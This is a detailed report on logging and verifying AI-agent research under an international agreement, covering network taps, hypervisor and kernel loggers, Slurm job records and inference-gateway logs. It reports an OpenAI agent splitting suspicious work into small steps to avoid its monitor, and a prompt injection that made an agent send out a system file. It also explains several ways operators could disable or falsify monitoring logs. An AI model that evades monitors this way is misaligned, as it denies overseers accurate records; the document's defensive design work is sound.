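The isolated computers are a bigger risk, because they handle model weights and customers' data, and some belong to the verifier. A malicious one could send a single bit out of the room by deliberately failing a check. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

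Some failed checks are much more suspicious than others. If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the data matches but the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or somebody may have recorded the wrong software version. If the isolated clusters disagree with one another, the operator may not be at fault.

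### Prototypes in late 2026

Nobody appears to have built the complete system. When Cankaya and colleagues published their design in June, they had only a software simulation of the warden. It handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built wardens that run at full speed, but for owners who trust them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

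The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design tested the hashing in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind at 512 bytes and below. A BlueField-3 card hashed only about 162 gigabits a second. The firm concludes that using a whole server for every link is probably unacceptable where a verifier has to hash more than 10,000 links, and that some plans will need specialized chips. It hasn't tested such chips yet.

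The choice of hash function is also unresolved. The two functions that kept up with 1,500-byte packets depend on a secret key, and neither is designed to resist an attacker who has it. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the operator would need the key because it has to recompute every hash. BLAKE3 doesn't need a secret key, but it kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. Its speed is less of a problem on front-end links, which carry much less than 400 gigabits a second.

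Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design and another group, Ulyssean, have made prototype taps, and that Amodo has used DPUs to limit bandwidth. Amodo is also building a pilot that combines taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of tap, cites a status report in which Amodo listed 17 pieces of engineering that the approach needs. Only four were active, and six had not started.

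## Logging in the hypervisor and operating system

An experiment that stays inside one server may send no data over a tapped cable, so a verifier needs a logger on the server itself to record it. The logger could run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or send data. If the data center divides its servers into virtual machines, the logger could also run in the hypervisor, the layer underneath that runs each operating system as a guest.

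### What a hypervisor can record

A hypervisor starts, pauses and stops virtual machines, so it can log when each one ran and how much memory it had. Most of the time, a virtual machine (the "guest") runs directly on the processor. When the guest needs the hypervisor's help, for example to reach a disk or network card that the hypervisor manages, the processor saves the guest's state and passes control to the hypervisor with a code for the reason. This cycle repeats millions of times a second, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's system for encrypting virtual machines. A log of every cycle would be enormous, but a log of only the disk and network requests would be more manageable.

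On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can also read and change everything in the guest's memory. In the optimizer test, that would include train.py and, on the agent's own server, the decrypted text of the 400 model calls. This data is hard to find because memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and nothing on a page identifies the program that uses it. A server with two terabytes of memory has about 500 million pages.

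### Inspecting a guest from outside

Security researchers first worked on this problem to catch hackers. A detector inside the operating system can observe the machine's activity closely, but an intruder who takes over the system can disable it. A detector on the network is harder to attack but can't observe what happens inside the machine. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) proposed running the detector outside the virtual machine and letting it read that machine's memory through the hypervisor, a technique the paper called virtual machine introspection.

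The Livewire prototype combined a modified VMware hypervisor with a tool for analyzing crashed Linux systems. The tool was built around how Linux arranges its data, so it could turn raw memory into a list of running programs. One module, the "lie detector", compared that list with one obtained from the guest operating system. It worked especially well against rootkits, which intruders use to hide their activity, because the rootkits removed the intruders' programs from the guest's list but not from memory. Another module stopped the virtual machine whenever something tried to change protected parts of the kernel, and it didn't measurably slow normal work.

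Livewire's lie detector is its most useful part for an agreement, because it checks the operator's account against evidence from a lower layer. But Livewire was fast partly because its checks were simple. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that monitoring every system call (a program's request to the kernel) could slow the machine considerably, and a log of an agent's work would have to record many of those calls.

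### When the guest wants to mislead the inspector

*SoK* (Jain, Baig et al., 2014) surveyed the tools that had followed and found that all of them implicitly assumed the guest operating system was benign. Linux keeps one list of programs for display and a separate structure for deciding which program runs next, so a rootkit can delete itself from the list and keep running. A tool that reads only the list will miss it. Someone who controls the kernel can also swap two fields in its records, so that the tool reads the wrong data.

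Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is the engineering problem of turning a guest's bytes into a list of programs and files, assuming nobody has set up the guest to mislead the inspector. They considered this largely solved. The strong version drops that assumption, and they considered it unsolved. A verifier faces the strong version, because a developer who administers the guest can install any kernel.

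Many of these tools also inspect memory only at intervals. One that Jain and colleagues describe took 50 milliseconds per scan and slowed the machine by about 1% when it ran every five seconds. At that rate, it would scan memory 3,600 times during each of the agent's training jobs, but many of the commands that set up the job would start and finish between scans.

Jain and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement that the guest's operating system stay unmodified. A modified kernel could send the hypervisor evidence that it had handled a program's request correctly, and the hypervisor could check the evidence without trusting the kernel. Cloud customers might refuse to change their kernels, but an agreement could require them to.

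### Why hypervisors record less in AI clusters

Many AI clusters have no hypervisor. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes servers that run without one and use DPUs to keep customers apart. CoreWeave had 43 data centers at the end of 2025, and it counts nine of the ten leading model providers as customers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel's *CoreWeave* explains that nearly all the company's customers rent whole machines, so it doesn't need a hypervisor to divide a machine between them. Lambda, another provider, says its largest customers have also chosen servers without a hypervisor, and AWS's Nitro cards make such servers possible on AWS.

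But Nebius and Crusoe, which also don't split up their GPU servers, still use virtual machines, which are quicker to set up and help isolate customers' networks. According to SemiAnalysis, Nebius does so even for customers who use all eight GPUs in a server. A hypervisor log would therefore cover only some data centers, and there don't seem to be figures for what share of the market that is. A developer who wanted to avoid the log could rent from a provider that doesn't use a hypervisor.

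Even where there is a hypervisor, it may give the guest direct access to the accelerators, which is called passthrough. The guest's driver then sends commands straight to the chip, so the hypervisor can log that a virtual machine had eight GPUs for five hours, but not the individual commands. Passthrough is probably the usual choice when a customer rents whole GPUs, because it slows them so little. Akash Network, which sells cloud computing, cites measurements in which GPUs with passthrough ran at 96% to 100% of their speed without virtualization. Solid evidence on how many providers use passthrough is hard to find.

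Confidential virtual machines also prevent the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory, because the processor encrypts it. AMD's version also encrypts the guest's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, and detects tampering with memory. The hypervisor can still log when the guest ran and when it requested a service from the hypervisor, and it can still shut the guest down. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that ordinary introspection fails on every confidential platform. It describes these machines as a primary choice for sensitive cloud work, including some AI inference, but there appear to be no public figures for how much AI computing runs on them.

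Researchers have found ways to inspect confidential virtual machines again. *00SEVen* (2024) places an inspector inside the virtual machine, at a privilege level on AMD processors that the guest kernel can't reach. On Arm processors, RealmEye puts the inspector in the trusted software that manages confidential machines. It detected a real rootkit that was hiding programs and intercepting system calls on a simulated Arm machine.

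Both systems report to the virtual machine's owner, which under an agreement would usually be the developer, but a verifier could insist on receiving the reports instead. RealmEye would suit this fairly well because it can choose its inspection times without revealing them to the hypervisor. Qu and colleagues considered a hypervisor that warns the guest before an inspection, giving it time to hide the evidence. In an ordinary cloud, the provider would have to conspire with an intruder to do this, but under an agreement the same operator may run both the hypervisor and the guest. The hypervisor can still block the guest from running or the results from being forwarded, so the verifier would have to treat missing reports as a fault that the operator must explain.

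### Small programs inside the kernel

On a server without a hypervisor, the kernel is the lowest layer of software that can readily connect a running program with its user and files. Linux's eBPF feature lets an administrator add small programs to the kernel without rewriting it. The administrator attaches each program to an event, such as the opening of a file, and it runs every time that event occurs. Before a program can run, the kernel checks that it will finish and that it can't reach memory it shouldn't. These checks and a stack, or temporary working space, of only 512 bytes keep each program simple, so most of the analysis happens in an ordinary program outside the kernel.

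Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF to link an agent's conversation with its model to what the agent then did on the computer. Some of AgentSight's probes attach to the encryption library that the agent uses, where they copy requests before encryption and answers after decryption. Others log system calls. A separate program then links the two records in three ways:

- It traces which programs the agent started, and which further programs those started.
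- It looks for actions that follow a model's answer within 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- It looks for file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both the answer and the system calls.

A second language model reads the result and looks for suspicious behavior.

Suppose the model's response to call 212 instructs agent 17 to rewrite train.py and submit job 55120. AgentSight could link that response, the change to the file and the command that submitted the job. These linked records would be much better evidence than a power reading or a packet count that an agent started the experiment.

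Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by 0.4% to 4.9% on three programming tasks, with an average of 2.9%. In a security test, instructions hidden on a web page caused an agent to send a system file to an attacker. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. In another test, AgentSight recorded six agents working together and showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking the same files.

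These demonstrations are promising, but they don't include an administrator who tries to defeat the logger. The AgentSight paper calls its observation points "tamper-proof boundaries". That may be fair for an agent without administrator rights, but the operator can change both the kernel and the encryption library.

### Labels that survive a delay

AgentSight can lose track of an action that happens long after the model's answer. For example, an agent could write a script and have cron, Linux's built-in timer, run it an hour later. The agent didn't start cron, and the script would run far more than 500 milliseconds after the answer.

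*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with lasting labels. The system gives each new, independent prompt a number. Programs the agent starts and files it writes inherit that number. If another program opens or runs one of those files, even the next day, that program picks up the number too. Network connections can also carry labels from one program to another.

In the main test, an agent installed a script that opened a connection for an attacker when cron later ran it. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the conversation that had produced the script. In another test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file, and an agent in a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

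The labels make AgentLoupe slower than AgentSight on some tasks. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to the time of three tasks, while AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% in the same tests. The log would be a reasonable size. The cron test produced 165 entries for five exchanges with the model, and at that rate the 400 calls in the optimizer test would produce about 13,000 entries.

Research agents may well queue experiments to run overnight, so lasting labels would be valuable, but AgentLoupe keeps its labels in one machine's kernel. The label from call 212 could follow train.py to the command that submits job 55120, but the job then runs on eight other servers. Somebody would have to make the job scheduler pass the label on to those servers.

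Labels can also spread too far. Bao and colleagues limit this by starting a new number with each independent prompt, but they haven't measured how often labels are wrong or missing. Even a correct label could mislead a verifier. If a human researcher replaced the optimizer in the agent's train.py with a new idea and ran it, the label could still point to the agent because of the file's history, even though the human designed the experiment.

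eBPF can also log a program's requests to the GPU driver. Gogela (2025), in *Fingeprinting GPU workloads with eBPF*, used the frequency and timing of calls to Nvidia's driver to tell training, inference and cryptocurrency mining apart. Gogela reports "high accuracy" but no figure, so it is hard to compare this method with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Its advantage is that the same kernel can also log which user started the program and which files it opened.

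### Who can switch the logs off

Anyone with full administrator rights on the server can normally stop an eBPF logger or the program that collects its output. They can also load code into the kernel to hide activity. A developer that rents a whole server often has those rights, and may give them to an agent so that it can install software.

The provider sometimes keeps part of this control. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave's customers don't by default get systemd, which Linux normally uses to manage background services, and that many tools for measuring performance are unavailable. CoreWeave also logs sessions with privileged access, including keystrokes and system calls. If a provider ran the kernel log and kept the administrator rights, a developer couldn't falsify the log on its own.

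A gap in the kernel's log is easiest to find by comparing it with records from other layers.

| Interference | Who could do it | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the logger | Server administrator, or an agent with the same rights | Entries stop while the BMC still reports high power |
| Using an encryption library that the logger doesn't cover | Whoever writes the agent's software | The DPU records connections to the model, but the log has no text for them |
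| Producing more events than the logger can handle | Any busy program | The log marks data as incomplete, as AgentLoupe does for cut-off messages |
| Hiding a program from the guest's own list | Anyone who can alter the kernel | An inspector outside the guest finds the program in memory |
| Pausing the whole virtual machine | Whoever runs the hypervisor | The guest's log falls silent, and the hypervisor's log should show a pause |
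| Starting a different operating system | Server administrator or a technician | The BMC records a restart and a change of startup disk |

Numbering the entries would reveal short gaps in the log, as it would in an accelerator's sealed log, provided the logger also sent an entry every minute when nothing had happened.

If a kernel omitted certain programs from its log from the day it was installed, the log would show no gap. The verifier could require an approved kernel that refuses to load new code, and check it by attestation at startup. CoreWeave already has the parts of such a check, according to Nanos and colleagues, who describe measured startup and remote attestation before work begins. But flaws in Linux could let somebody alter the kernel after startup. Jain and colleagues counted 903 reported vulnerabilities in Linux over about eight years, against 24 in the hypervisor Xen.

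A logger at *00SEVen*'s higher privilege level would be safer, because an administrator who took over the guest's kernel still couldn't change it. The verifier would have to approve the logger, and the processor's attestation would show that it was present at startup. However, Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's protection, like Nvidia's, isn't meant to withstand physical attacks by whoever houses the server. Researchers have also exploited firmware flaws in first-generation chips to extract the secret that attestation relies on, which let them forge reports.

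## Logging in the job scheduler

A kernel log covers only one server, but each of the agent's 12 training jobs runs on eight. The job scheduler records each job in a single entry, and it is normally the lowest layer that handles an experiment as one unit. Every job has to get its accelerators from the scheduler, so on a well-run cluster its log should miss few jobs.

### From the queue to the accounting record

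Slurm is a free scheduler that many supercomputers and AI clusters use. Suppose agent 17 wants to test optimizer B.

1. The agent writes a short script that runs train.py, and submits it with a request for eight servers.
2. Slurm gives the job a number, 55120, and puts it in a queue. The job's place depends on priorities that the cluster's administrators set.
3. When eight servers are free, Slurm assigns them to the job and starts the script.
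4. When the program finishes, crashes or runs out of time, or somebody cancels it, Slurm frees the servers and completes the job's record in a database.

The main alternative to Slurm is Kubernetes, which assigns servers to containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). Kubernetes has no long-term accounting database like Slurm's and by default deletes event records after an hour, so an operator would have to add a permanent log.

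Slurm can report more than 100 fields for each job, according to SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that prints the records. These are the most useful ones, with invented values for job 55120.

| Field | Sample value | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | agent-svc | Many agents may share it |
| Account (the project) | core-research | Somebody can change it later |
| Job name | opt-test-07 | The submitter can type anything |
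| Command | sbatch --nodes=8 --gpus-per-node=8 opt-test.sh | It leaves out the contents of the script |
| Container image | /images/train-v31 | It is a location, and the file there can change |
| Nodes (servers) | R12-[1-8] | It doesn't show how busy they were |
| Submitted, started, ended | 13:59, 14:00, 19:00 | They cover the job as a whole, not experiments inside it |
| State and exit code | Completed, 0 | Zero means only that the program reported no error |

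Slurm can also keep a copy of the script, but only if an administrator has enabled this. Even then, the script may do little more than start train.py, which Slurm doesn't copy. These fields could still supply much of what Dean and Larsen want companies to log about research jobs.

The scheduler's records also cover unpublished work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which describes experiments on a Slurm cluster, acknowledges that the project used more computing than its final runs required, and that the paper doesn't report all the failed, cancelled and relaunched jobs. The cluster's scheduler should have an entry for each of them.

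### What the records reveal about a laboratory

The best recent example is *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), which analyzes Slurm records from early 2025. The records come from a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs that a single project used to adapt language models for medicine.

| Servers per job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 9.5% | 2.8% |
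| 5 to 16 | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Even without the job names, an outsider could have followed the project's progress from the jobs' sizes and dates. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers, which continued training existing models on new text, ran from mid-January to early March. From mid-February, the staff submitted more and more jobs on 3 to 16 servers, probably to fine-tune the resulting models. The agent's jobs in the optimizer test use eight servers each, so a verifier who saw only their size would probably mistake them for fine-tuning.

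Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of the GPU time. Staff usually asked for more training steps than they needed and stopped the job when the model no longer improved, so a cancellation doesn't necessarily mean the computing was wasted. An auditor who skipped cancelled jobs would miss most of the work. Failed jobs were 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of the GPU time, because most of them crashed early.

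Older traces show a similar split between many small jobs and a few huge ones. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2023, one running Slurm and the other Kubernetes. On the Kubernetes cluster, pretraining (the main training run on a huge body of text) made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of GPU time, while model evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time. Debugging jobs ranged widely in size, so size alone would not have identified them. The researchers sorted jobs by the division that ran them and by details such as job names, which left some jobs unclassified. This worked reasonably well in a laboratory where nobody had a reason to choose misleading names.

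Failures were also common in older clusters. On one of the two research clusters studied in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), only 60% of scheduled jobs completed, so a verifier can't treat every unfinished job as suspicious.

All these traces were collected before agents ran much of the research, and there doesn't appear to be a public trace from a cluster where agents submit most of the jobs. The number of small experiments has probably grown since then.

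How closely an auditor needs to examine small jobs depends on the rule. To check a cap on capabilities research, an auditor of the Japanese cluster could have covered almost three-quarters of the GPU time by examining 3.3% of the jobs. To check a ban on agents doing certain research, the auditor would have to examine the small jobs too. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that over 28,000 jobs were submitted to one company cluster in a week, so software would have to review most of them.

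### Joining job records to chip readings on Perlmutter

A scheduler's record shows which accelerators a job had, but not what the job did with them. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, uses telemetry to examine GPU activity in 75,703 jobs that ran in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

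Every ten seconds, monitoring software on Perlmutter recorded each GPU's activity, memory use, energy and temperature. These readings included the time, server and GPU, but no job number. Slurm's records listed each job's number, servers, and start and end times. The researchers therefore assigned each reading to the job running on that server at that moment.

They call this method robust but report no error rate, so its exact accuracy is unknown. It probably made few mistakes, because Perlmutter gives each job whole servers and few readings could belong to more than one job. Most errors would be near the start or end of a job. A five-hour job produces 1,800 readings per GPU, so one wrong reading at each end would hardly matter. On a cluster where jobs share servers, the scheduler would also have to record which GPUs each job received.

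The combined data showed, for example, that 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs, which neither source could show alone. A verifier who relied only on Slurm's records would have counted all four as working.

A verifier would have to clean the data differently, though. Cankur and colleagues dropped readings that matched no job, jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that used their GPUs less than 1% of the time on average. These filters make sense in a study of scientific computing, but unmatched readings are the best evidence of work outside the scheduler, and an administrator could use a staff account to hide an experiment. The three-minute limit would also exclude many small experiments. The median job in the Shanghai clusters lasted two minutes, and Andrej Karpathy's agent took only about four minutes per experiment.

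### Misleading names

Sorting jobs by their names and commands is unreliable even when nobody is cheating. In *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications*, Cankur (2026) analyzed Perlmutter data from 2023 and counted a job as machine learning if its command contained any of 18 words, such as "training", "pytorch" or "activation". Cankur warns that this can miss some machine-learning jobs and include other jobs by mistake. The method would miss job 55120, the optimizer test, because its command contains none of the words. It could also count a chemist's calculation of activation energies as machine learning.

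A verifier could use the chips' readings to catch a cheating operator who names a training job "support-bot-eval", but not one who names it "support-bot-tuning", because tuning is also training. To detect the second false name, the verifier would have to compare it with the job's code and data.

### Many experiments in one reservation

A job can also contain other jobs. The agent could reserve 64 accelerators for 60 hours under the name "dev-session" and start a second scheduler inside the reservation, such as Ray, a widely used program that distributes Python tasks across servers. All 12 training jobs could run there one after another, and Slurm would make one entry instead of 12. If the experiments each took four minutes on one accelerator, more than 50,000 of them would fit.

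Slurm can divide a job into steps, each with its own record, but it typically creates a step only when the script starts a program with Slurm's launch command, srun. If a second scheduler launches programs itself, Slurm creates no step records for them. An auditor also has to ask for step records. *NLR HPC Eagle Jobs Data and Additional Energy Metrics* (Clark, Selensky and Menear, 2026), a public release of job records from a US national laboratory's Eagle supercomputer, leaves them out.

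A long reservation isn't good evidence of hidden experiments, since 13.6% of the jobs on 17 to 32 servers in the Japanese cluster ran for more than a week. Twelve launches of train.py in the servers' kernel logs, or 12 separate reads of the same training data recorded by the network cards, would be stronger evidence. A single training run also restarts after a crash, but it normally continues from its last saved weights, whereas a new experiment usually doesn't load the previous one's weights.

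An agreement could limit how long a job may run. A 48-hour limit, like Perlmutter's, would at least split "dev-session" in two. Long training runs could save their weights and continue in a new job, though this would be less convenient. A better rule would allow a second scheduler only if it logged each experiment in the same form as the main one.

A model server is a harmless example of the same problem. It may run for weeks as one job while answering millions of requests, so the scheduler's log would have no separate entries for the agent's 400 model calls.

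### Edited and missing entries

Slurm's administrators can change a job's record after the job has finished. ManKier describes one tool for this, *sjobexitmod*, as modifying "a completed job". According to SchedMD, administrators can alter the comments, a summary of the exit codes and the list of resources, which can include GPUs. Coordinators, who manage some of the users, can move jobs to a different account. Anyone who controls the underlying database can presumably change everything else.

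The management controllers' power readings would expose a deleted entry but not a relabeled one. Under a cap on capabilities research, an administrator could therefore hide a violation by changing job 55120's label from "core-research" to "customer-support". The verifier could detect this only with a copy of the entry, or a commitment to it, from before the edit.

An administrator can also bypass the scheduler, either by logging in to a server and starting train.py directly or by withdrawing eight servers under the pretense of maintenance and running experiments on them. Either way, chips would be busy with no matching job. But the verifier would need complete readings and accurate clocks to be sure of this. In the Eagle data, the energy fields are empty for jobs without monitoring, and some timestamps may be off by an hour when the clocks change. A one-hour error would put a fifth of a five-hour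 job's readings outside the job's recorded times, making them look like secret work.

### What to require at submission

A verifier should require a hash of the code, configuration and container image for every job. The scheduler should copy these files to storage that the submitter can't change, then hash the copies and run the job from them. If it hashed the originals, the agent could replace train.py while the job waited in the queue. The hashes also have to be sent off-site promptly. Slurm's comment fields could hold them, but administrators can edit those fields.

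Separate hashes for each part would be more informative than one for everything. In the optimizer test, a verifier might see 12 jobs with the same container image and 12 different versions of the code. This would suggest a series of related experiments, even to someone who can't read the code. The verifier couldn't tell from the hashes what the experiments were about, so the operator must keep the copies for inspection. A program could also download more code after it starts, so the agreement would have to forbid that or require the job to log what it downloads.

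Storing the code would take little space. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a collection of 500 training jobs from a 1,024-GPU cluster, with their code, logs and hardware readings. The jobs shared a codebase of about 40,000 lines. At 40 bytes per line, saving a full copy of a codebase that size for each of the 28,000 weekly jobs in *BootSeer* would take about 45 gigabytes a week. Container images are much larger, but many jobs use the same one.

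Each entry should also identify the agent that submitted the job and the person or agent that assigned the task. Each agent would need its own credentials for this, instead of a shared account like "agent-svc". The operator may not want to give a rival government its researchers' names, but it could replace each name with a consistent code. The Eagle data uses hashes this way.

The scheduler should number its entries and send the verifier a commitment when a job enters the queue, starts and ends. Corrections should be new entries that leave the old ones intact. An auditor should also ask for every run of a job, because if Slurm restarts a job under the same job ID, the sacct command shows only the latest run by default. A job that ran for four hours, restarted and ran for one more could then look like a one-hour job.

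The identifier is the easiest of these requirements to evade, because an agent could submit a job with a researcher's password. An agent can't touch a physical security key, so the operator could require people to touch one whenever they submit a job themselves. But a researcher could still touch the key for an experiment that an agent had designed.

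## Logging model calls at the inference gateway

A job record can show who submitted an experiment without showing who designed it. Evidence of the design usually comes from the agent's exchanges with its model. In the optimizer test, the agent made 400 calls to a model, all through the inference gateway.

### The path of one call

In call 212, agent 17 asks for an update rule that uses less memory.

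1. The agent's program assembles a request. It contains the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, the current train.py and a list of tools that the model may use, such as a command for submitting jobs.
2. The program sends the request to the gateway with an API key.
3. The gateway checks that the key is valid for model M and forwards the request to a server with spare capacity.
4. The server cuts the text into tokens and runs the model, which usually writes out some reasoning before its answer.
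5. The answer returns through the gateway. It includes the new code and a tool request to save the code and submit job 55120.
6. The agent's program carries out the tool request and reports the result to the model in call 213.

The gateway can log all of this except the tool's execution, which happens elsewhere. Many of the values come from other programs, so the log can contain false values even if the gateway records exactly what it receives.

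| Field | Invented entry for call 212 | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Key "research-17" | The agent's program |
| Time | 13:58:10 to 13:58:48 | The gateway's clock |
| Model and version | Model M, third version | The model server's settings |
| Prompt | Rewrite the update rule to use less memory, plus the earlier conversation | The agent's program |
| Answer | Reasoning and new code | The model server |
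| Tool request | Save train.py and submit opt-test.sh | The model server, as part of the answer |
| Token counts | 212,000 in, 700 out | The model server |

The inference gateway records more about agent research than any other single logging point, because the agent's decisions pass through its model calls. The logged text usually includes the idea behind an experiment and the agent's interpretation of the results. The logs also cover research that needs no training job.

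The prompts are also the best available evidence of who designed an experiment. If a researcher told the agent to make the optimizer store one number per weight instead of two, a person had the idea. If the researcher told it to find a better optimizer, the agent probably did. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a person could paste in an idea from another model.

Gateway logs also repeat much of their text, which helps if an entry is deleted. A model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's program normally resends the conversation each time. If somebody deleted call 212 from the log, most of its text would still appear in call 213 and many later calls. New calls eventually stop including that text, because agents shorten their histories when they get too long.

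This repetition makes the log bigger but still manageable. If each of the 400 calls added 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the prompts would total about 80 million tokens, or 320 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. Storing each passage only once would reduce that to 1.6 megabytes.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a whole company's inference servers output around a terabyte of tokens a day. A year of that would fit on about 18 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Prompts would take more space, but even 100 times as much text would be far less than the 1,260 petabytes a year that an operator might have to store from a network tap.

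### What developers already record

OpenAI uses an automated monitor to look for misbehavior by its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that in standard deployments the monitor can read the full conversation, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output. OpenAI said the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in custom or local setups.

Outside testers reached a less favorable estimate of the monitoring's coverage. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research tested the monitoring with access to OpenAI's code and staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for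 monitoring. For agents that used models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through an OpenAI interface called the Responses API, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

These estimates don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since they may cover different traffic at different times. But the lower range is more relevant to automated research, because a developer's custom research agents would probably call models through an API. If the optimizer test were typical of that traffic, between 24 and 100 of its 400 calls would go unmonitored. The gaps probably cluster, though, so one unusual setup could leave all 400 unmonitored.

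The testers also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though Cross notes that the testers haven't verified this.

A monitor can also read a conversation without storing it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how long it keeps records of its own researchers' calls, and a verifier would need those records to last for months at least.

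OpenAI's monitoring also has a different purpose from a verifier's. It looks for agents that misbehave, so it is not meant to flag an agent that improves an optimizer at its employer's request. A verifier would have to search the same conversations for forbidden research.

OpenAI has already sorted some of its agents' work by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* reports the company's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help, which were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI can presumably also estimate how many of its agents' tasks involve training, though a verifier would want to check the labels.

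Whoever reads the log also has to read calls together. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI agent that divided suspicious work into smaller steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. Research can also look harmless in pieces when no one is trying to hide it. For example, one call could pass for routine programming help even if it belongs to a series of 400 that is plainly an attempt to build a better optimizer.

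### Calls that the gateway misses

The most direct gap is a call that goes straight to a model server, bypassing the gateway. The local setups outside OpenAI's monitoring may include some of these calls. An agreement should require model servers to accept requests only from a logged gateway, and should treat any exception the operator hasn't declared as a violation. The verifier could also compare the gateway's token totals with the chip-hours spent serving models. If the chips were busy for much longer than the logged calls required, the operator would have to explain the difference.

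Reinforcement learning produces a much larger volume of unlogged text. Each of the model's attempts at a task, called a rollout, is inference, but the training job often generates it on its own chips without using the gateway. A job that makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks would produce 640,000 rollouts, but it might leave only one entry in the scheduler's log and none in the gateway's.

Dean and Larsen count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's coding agents. They are right to include rollouts, because a rollout could itself be research. If the task is to make training code run faster, one of the 64 attempts might find a better optimizer. The training program should therefore log its rollouts in the same form as the gateway's calls, or at least store them and send the verifier a commitment.

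A developer's agents can also use another company's model. The other company's gateway then logs the call as customer traffic, and the developer's own gateway may have no record of it. Dean and Larsen count external computing among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because it can distort a company's figures without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each company state in its disclosures that it isn't using external computing. A developer could also route its outgoing calls through a gateway that logs them, and the verifier could compare those logs with the other company's records. The comparison would be much harder if the other company were in a country outside the agreement.

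Each agent should have its own key, because shared keys hide which agent made a call, just as shared accounts hide the caller in the scheduler's log. Each request should also include its task number. Adding the same numbers to the scheduler's records would link the 400 calls to the 12 jobs without guesswork about timing.

### Traffic under zero-data-retention terms

When a provider has promised not to keep a customer's text, the gateway may still log the API key, the time and the number of tokens. But without the text, a verifier can't tell whether the customer was doing optimizer research or processing a hospital's paperwork.

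Anthropic has narrowed this gap for its strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days of retention for what it calls Mythos-class models, even for customers with zero-retention terms, according to Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It says this is because some misuse is visible only across many requests, which is also true of research. The old terms still apply to other models, so a customer with zero-retention terms can do AI research on a weaker Claude model without Anthropic retaining the text.

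A thirty-day retention period is long enough to catch hackers but too short for an agreement that lets inspectors ask about a call months later. Anthropic makes exceptions to deletion for safety investigations and legal requirements, so a national law implementing the agreement could extend the period, though customers would object.

The text may also be stored in several places. According to the Claude Help Center, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in the customer's own cloud environment. If an AI developer under inspection uses Claude this way for its research, the evidence is in the developer's own account, and a verifier would have to find out whether the developer can delete it early.

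Anthropic also logs every time its staff read a retained conversation, and says the reviewers can't suppress or modify the log. This should reassure customers who worry about curious employees, but it is less useful to a foreign verifier, who has to consider whether the company itself could alter the log.

Dean and Larsen's log format also allows zero retention for a developer's own agents, but an agreement on automated research should not allow this. To protect its trade secrets, the developer can store the text and give the verifier only hashes of it until an inspection.

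### When the provider supplies the evidence

A log that stores every call can still contain false entries. The developer runs the gateway and the model servers, so it could record a false model name, a false token count or a conversation that never happened.

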